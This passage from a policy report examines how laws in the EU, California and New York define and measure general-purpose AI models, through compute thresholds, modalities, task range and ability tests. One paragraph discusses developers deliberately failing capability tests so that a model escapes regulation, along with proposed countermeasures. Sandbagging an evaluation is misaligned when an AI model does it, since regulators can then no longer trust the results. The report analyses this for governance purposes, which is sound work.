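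### Human calibration and newer models

Nobody had calibrated the ADeLe levels against human results when Burden and colleagues ran their trial, so the scores in the table do not correspond to particular shares of the population. If the levels had their intended meaning, a threshold of 4.0 would require a model to answer half of the questions that only 1 person in 10,000 can answer, which is a very demanding interpretation of "competently".

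To attempt the calibration, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, collected human results from school assessments and other reasoning tests, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world population would do on the same questions. Each additional level on the original scales was assumed to divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The estimated factor was about 17 for attention but only about 1 for comprehension and expression, so higher levels of comprehension and expression were hardly more difficult for people.

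This is a problem for averaging because attention and comprehension are both among the four domains. A model that scores 5 in attention and 3 in comprehension has the same average for those two domains as a model with those scores reversed. If the new estimates are right, the first model's result is far more exceptional by human standards. A separate threshold for each domain would avoid the problem, because a level would not have to mean the same thing in every domain.

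The new estimates are also shaky. To check the method, Romero and colleagues asked language models to infer the results of a full group of test-takers from those of a subgroup. The estimates correlated with the real results at more than 0.92 for one set of reasoning tests, but at only about 0.5 to 0.7 for an international maths and science assessment. On that assessment, the subgroup's unadjusted success rates did better, at about 0.83. In its analysis, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered the extrapolation to the world population too fragile to use.

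The same analysis compared 21 language models with a narrower group of people, 13- and 14-year-olds who had taken the maths and science assessment. The best models reached the level of good students between mid-2023 and mid-2024 wherever a comparison was possible. Newer models have gone much further. In each group of abilities, at least one model has exceeded level 5.

The leading models would therefore probably pass a threshold of 4.0 under any of the rules in the earlier table. That would matter only if regulators reacted by raising the threshold. Burden and colleagues want them to recalibrate it periodically as models improve, but an older model does not become less general because newer ones are better. Better tests or new evidence about human performance would be stronger reasons to change the threshold.

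A threshold above 5 would also be unreliable, because the test has no questions rated above that level. Scores such as o1's 5.33 depend on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. To do this, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at an imaginary level 20.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, still offers the original text-only question set, although it invites researchers to add questions, levels and abilities. Microsoft expects that the method can be extended to robots and multimodal models. For now, researchers would need a new set of tests to apply the framework to a robot model that could cook and clean but not write.

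### Graded scales of generality

The framework produces four scores, then reduces them to the yes-or-no answer that the Act requires. Other researchers grade generality or treat it separately from performance. The *Levels of AGI* framework has five named levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", but divides breadth only into narrow and general. Under this framework, a chess program can be superhuman but narrow and a chatbot general but only emerging.

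This separation suits the Act better than an average does, because a narrow model cannot count as general just by performing extremely well in its own domain. GPT-3.5 Turbo would be easy to describe as general but not very capable, whereas an average counts its modest ability against its generality. However, dividing models into narrow and general leaves no category for intermediate cases such as the protein model ESM3.

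Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They profile AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited outside control, by grading each on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They apply the scheme to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Waymo's self-driving car, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools.

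Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that without grades of autonomy, regulators will apply identical standards to very different agents, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. The same argument applies to generality. With several grades, a protein model could have duties between those of a transcription model and a chatbot, and a small measurement error would move a model by one grade instead of into or out of the law's scope.

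The AI Act has no intermediate category for models that are only fairly general. Graded scales also do not solve the hardest measurement problem, because someone still has to decide how many abilities or tasks separate one grade from the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade complete agents, so a regulator who used their scale to classify models would also have to decide in advance which tools the models could use.

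## Combining the criteria into one decision

A model often meets some of the criteria (training compute, modalities, language output, task range and measured ability) but not others, so a regulator who uses more than one needs a rule to reach a single yes or no. Lawmakers have used four such rules: requiring a model to meet every criterion, accepting any one, applying a quick filter before a closer test, and letting an official weigh a list of factors.

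### Four rules and the errors they produce

Suppose a regulator has three tests with unrelated errors, and 90 percent of general-purpose models and 10 percent of narrow ones pass each test. If a model must pass all three to count as general-purpose, 0.9^3, or about 73 percent, of general-purpose models qualify, but only 0.1 percent of narrow ones do. If passing any one test is enough, 99.9 percent of general-purpose models qualify, but so do 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent, of narrow ones. Real tests tend to share some errors, which makes these differences smaller but does not reverse them.

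Requiring a model to meet every criterion therefore suits a legislature more worried about burdening the wrong companies than about missing a model. It also helps developers in a dispute, because the authority loses if it fails to establish even one criterion. US lawmakers have mostly chosen this rule.

Accepting any one criterion, as the AI Act does for its systemic-risk tier, has the opposite effects. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer has to avoid both conditions to keep a model out of the tier.

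With a filter such as the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the burden of proof depends on which side of the threshold a model falls. *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or once it knows that the model will. The provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the systemic-risk tier. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case itself, so a filter tends to miss general-purpose models there.

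Weighing a list of factors can in principle avoid the errors of the other rules, because an official can disregard a factor that is misleading in a particular case. But developers can't easily predict the result, and two careful officials may disagree. The official must first justify the decision, and the burden of proof then shifts to the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons.

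### The seven factors in Annex XIII

The AI Act's list of factors is Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The Commission must take these factors into account when it designates a model as a systemic risk:

- The number of parameters.
- The quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens. The annex does not mention how varied the data are, so a trillion tokens of chess games would count as much as a trillion tokens of general text.
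- Training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy that training required. The alternatives are useful when a developer has not published a FLOP figure.
- Input and output modalities, including the state of the art for each modality and special types of data such as biological sequences.
- Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. These include the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new and distinct tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.
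- Reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.
- The number of registered end users.

Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so it does not supply the missing test of whether a model is general-purpose. Several of its factors, such as the number of users, have nothing to do with generality, since a service that only transcribes speech could have 10,000 business customers and a million other users.

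The evaluation factor is an exception because it names the number of tasks and the ability to learn new ones, which is more specific than anything in Article 3(63). A regulator could reasonably use these measures for the basic definition, but the Act does not require it. The European Commission's edition of *Recital 111* adds to the confusion by stating that the thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality", even though the tier only contains models already found to be general.

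The recital calls for an "overall assessment" of the factors, and the annex gives them no weights. This flexibility is easier to defend for a few leading models than for the basic category. The Commission can study each leading model in detail, and the Act requires it to publish a list of those in the tier. It could not do the same for every small developer that is unsure whether its model falls in the basic category.

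The Commission can also amend the annex and the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. It cannot use those powers to change the wording of Article 3(63).

### Foundation models in US law

California and New York now define a "foundation model" in the same three parts. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. In the copy kept by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*), a foundation model must meet all of these conditions:

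1. Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
2. Its developer designed it for "generality of output".
3. It is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

A foundation model counts as a "frontier model", and its developer has duties, only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

California's definition differs from the EU's in three ways. It requires broad training data, it includes adaptability, and it uses the phrase "designed for", which refers to the developer's intention rather than the model's capabilities. A company could therefore argue that it designed a model for one purpose and discovered the others by accident.

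Like the EU's AI Act, the California law doesn't define "broad" or "wide range". This causes less trouble in California because the law also has a compute condition of 10^26 operations. Few companies can afford that much compute, and those that can have mostly used it to train models that are obviously general. A company with a model trained on 10^23 FLOP is much more likely to be unsure whether its model is general.

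New York started with a different rule. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, did not mention generality at all. A model counted as frontier in either of two cases:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.
- Its developer distilled it from such a model and spent more than $5 million on compute.

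A model had to meet all the conditions in either case. The cost condition could affect which models qualified. At the rate Heim and Koessler estimated, $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. A distilled model would need only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to cost $5 million.

The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced all this with California's wording. The legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026) records that it became law on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that enforcement starts in January 2027.

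Under the 2025 text, a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would probably have been a frontier model. The amendment corrected this error by excluding models that aren't foundation models. But it introduced another error, because a broadly capable model distilled from a frontier model no longer counts unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

The federal government once had a longer definition. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register in 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features. The training data are broad, the training is generally self-supervised, the parameters number in the tens of billions or more, and people can apply the model in many different settings. The model also performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The size and risk requirements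 could each exclude a plainly general model. For example, a versatile model with 7 billion parameters would have been too small to qualify.

The order did anticipate one form of evasion: a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that kept users from reaching its dangerous abilities. EU guidance could include a similar sentence for developers who hide part of a model's task range.

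The definition did not fully settle which companies had to report, because agencies had discretion over the technical conditions and could widen the set of models covered, as the law firm Covington noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. A new order, signed in June 2026, asks developers of "covered frontier models" to take part in voluntary reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define that term and leaves the decision to a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's cyber capabilities rather than its range of tasks.

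### A six-part definition compared with laws in force

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) uses a broader definition with six parts: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potentially high impact because of reach and risk. The researchers used it to record which parts appear in the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, and did not propose it as a legal test.

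Under the definition, general-purpose models "are characterized by" the first four properties but only "may be" advanced or high-impact. This distinction is sensible, since the last two properties belong to something like the systemic-risk tier. The researchers point out that a general-purpose model need not be near the state of the art.

Researchers found 52 definitions in 42 documents. Just over two-thirds do not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. The most common of the six elements in the researchers' framework is training on unlabelled data, which appears in 22 definitions. Another 18 contain none of the six, because they define generative AI by the content it produces. Only the EU's definitions together cover all six, although the researchers acknowledge that they based their framework partly on the AI Act.

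Most governments have thus defined something other than generality, so they don't have to measure it. Of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, 15 rely only on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. The EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and allow an authority to designate models, and South Korea considers how a model is used. The type of content is easy to check, but a definition based on it puts a model that only writes product slogans in the same class as one that can also do a company's accounts.

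### Six models and five criteria

The table applies the five criteria to six models. The text-to-image and robot models are hypothetical, with an assumed training compute of 10^24 FLOP. The robot model follows written instructions for many household jobs. The last column uses the four cognitive domains that Burden and colleagues chose and their preferred threshold of 4.0.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Modalities (in / out) | Generates language? | Task range | Measured ability |
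|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text-only language model | Below 10^23 | 1 / 1 | Yes | Wide, with modest quality | Probably below 4.0 |
| Speech-transcription model | 10^24 | 1 / 1 | Yes | Narrow | Excluded before testing |
| Text-to-image model | 10^24 | 1 / 1 | No | Disputed | No established test |
| Largest ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 3 / 3 | No | Several tasks in one field | Probably excluded before testing |
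| Gato | 3.8 × 10^21 | 3 / 2 | Yes, poorly | 604 training tasks, many similar | Not tested |
| Robot action model | 10^24 | 2 / 1 | No | Wide | No established test |

Requiring a model to meet all three criteria (training compute above 10^23 FLOP, language output and a wide task range) would exclude all six models in the table, while requiring only one would include all six. Neither rule separates the small language model from the transcription model, even though these two are the easiest for a person to tell apart.

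For the small language model, the compute and task-range criteria conflict. The Act's wording gives more weight to task range, provided that the model is competent. An assessor could determine its competence by testing whether people would accept its summaries, translations and answers.

The transcription model meets the conditions for compute and language output but can only transcribe. An assessor could confirm this in minutes by asking it to summarise a recording.

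Gato's long list of tasks suggests that it is general-purpose, though its uneven results count against this. An assessor could judge Gato's competence at simulated control tasks from the results DeepMind published, but would need new tests to judge its competence at conversation.

The robot model is harder to classify because there is no agreed test for it. ADeLe, the method that Burden and colleagues recommend, uses text questions, and trials in real kitchens are slow and expensive. The Commission could still observe the robot doing a dozen different jobs, which would be good evidence of its task range even without a score.

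People disagree about what the law means by a task, not about what the text-to-image model and the largest ESM3 can do, so more testing would not resolve these two cases. The Commission settled the question for text-to-image models by naming them in its criterion, and it could do the same for protein models by explicitly including or excluding them.

### Timing, cost, verification, gaming and ageing

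From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The annual review does not cover "foundation model", the term whose definition contains the three-part description of generality.

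Modalities and compute best meet California's standards, because developers know both before training but learn a model's task range and measured ability only afterwards.

Modalities and compute also take the least time and money to establish. Ability tests take more, but not necessarily much more. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Task range can take the most time and money, at least when someone has to show that a model is narrow.

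Outsiders can verify a model's modalities and task range by using it, but they see only what the provider has enabled. To verify training compute, they need records.

Developers can game the modality criterion more easily than the compute criterion. They can also fail ability tests on purpose, although Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers see the same scores as the regulator. Reputation will deter a company selling a general assistant more than one whose customers buy a single function and never look at the other scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator uses the provider's stated method and gets a substantially better result.

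Compute thresholds and modality counts go out of date faster than a standard of competent performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising benchmarks and thresholds every six months. These revisions are necessary because the systemic-risk tier compares models with the most advanced ones. A test of generality would need new questions from time to time, but its pass mark would not need to rise automatically.

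### Compute and modality first, ability tests for doubtful cases

A regulator could use compute and modality to get an early answer with little effort, then turn to task and ability tests, which are closer to the Act's definition. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for risky models. They would also allow precautionary duties based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

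Applied to generality, the approach could work as follows:

1. The developer checks compute and output. A model trained on broad text with more than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose, and most developers can stop there.
2. For a doubtful case, an assessor checks whether users can ask the model for different kinds of work. This takes minutes and would remove the transcription model.
3. If they can, the assessor tests a varied set of tasks or abilities, with a minimum standard for each.

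Doubtful cases would include models above the threshold that their developers believe are narrow, and models below it that follow open-ended instructions, especially if they were distilled from a larger general-purpose model. Without the second group, the approach would miss the small distilled models for which compute is least informative.

Hobbhahn and colleagues designed a similar sequence for the systemic-risk tier, using illustrative thresholds. A model first takes MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the 57-subject MMLU test, and must score at least 65 percent to continue. It then answers difficult science and mathematics questions, with minimum scores of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass both steps take the more expensive tests, including tests of coding agents.

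A test of generality should use the same sequence but stop at a different point. An assessor looking for the most advanced models can stop as soon as a model fails a hard test, but one looking for general models should continue after one such failure and stop once the model has passed enough different tests.

The way Hobbhahn and colleagues combine scores is also unsuitable for judging breadth. In their worked example, four benchmark results between 0 and 1 give a total by this formula:

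Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × coding − 5.25

GPT-4o, the reference model, scores 0.99. Suppose another model scores 0.9 on MMLU-Pro, 0.7 in science, 0.9 in mathematics and 0 in coding. Its total is 2.34 + 2.29 + 2.07 + 0 − 5.25, or about 1.45, so it passes easily despite solving none of the coding problems. That may be acceptable for a measure of overall capability, but a measure of range should record the failure in coding separately.

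The two-stage approach still depends on somebody noticing the doubtful models below the threshold. The AI Office could look for products advertised for many unrelated uses, or act on complaints from companies that build on a model and can't get its documentation. It would still miss some models, but probably fewer than if it relied on compute alone.

### Legal uncertainty for small developers

Small developers have good reason to prefer a plain compute threshold. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP knows from the start that it is below 10^23. Under a two-stage approach, it might finish training, run the tests and only then learn that it has duties it did not budget for. It may have no lawyer, and the maximum fine of €15 million could be many times its revenue. California's legislature shared this concern and stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies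 behind the frontier.

The cost and time of testing also matter. At the limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, six benchmarks could cost up to $6,000 and take up to 18 working days. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's rate, so the fees alone could add almost 9 percent, though that would be a very small expense for a large company.

The main reply is that a compute threshold alone would not give these companies the certainty it appears to offer. Article 3(63) makes generality the legal test, and the Commission's guidelines cannot change that. A versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can already be general-purpose under the exception in the guidelines, but its developer has no published test to consult. Publishing one would reduce the uncertainty. Only an amendment to the Act could replace generality with a compute threshold, and it would permanently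 exclude capable small models.

The Commission could also decide who bears the remaining risk. It could treat a model below the threshold as outside the category until the Commission shows otherwise, and apply duties only from the date of that decision. A developer that had honestly run a published test and kept the results could be protected from fines for the earlier period. Article 52 already lets providers in the systemic-risk tier present arguments and request reassessment. A shorter version of that procedure would help a small company more than additional guidance.

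This reply depends on a test that does not yet exist in usable form. Current benchmarks suit text models much better than robots or protein models. Until the Commission publishes a test, the objection remains serious for developers just below the threshold. In the meantime, the Commission could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples of small models that it does and does not consider general-purpose, with the tasks it counted for each.
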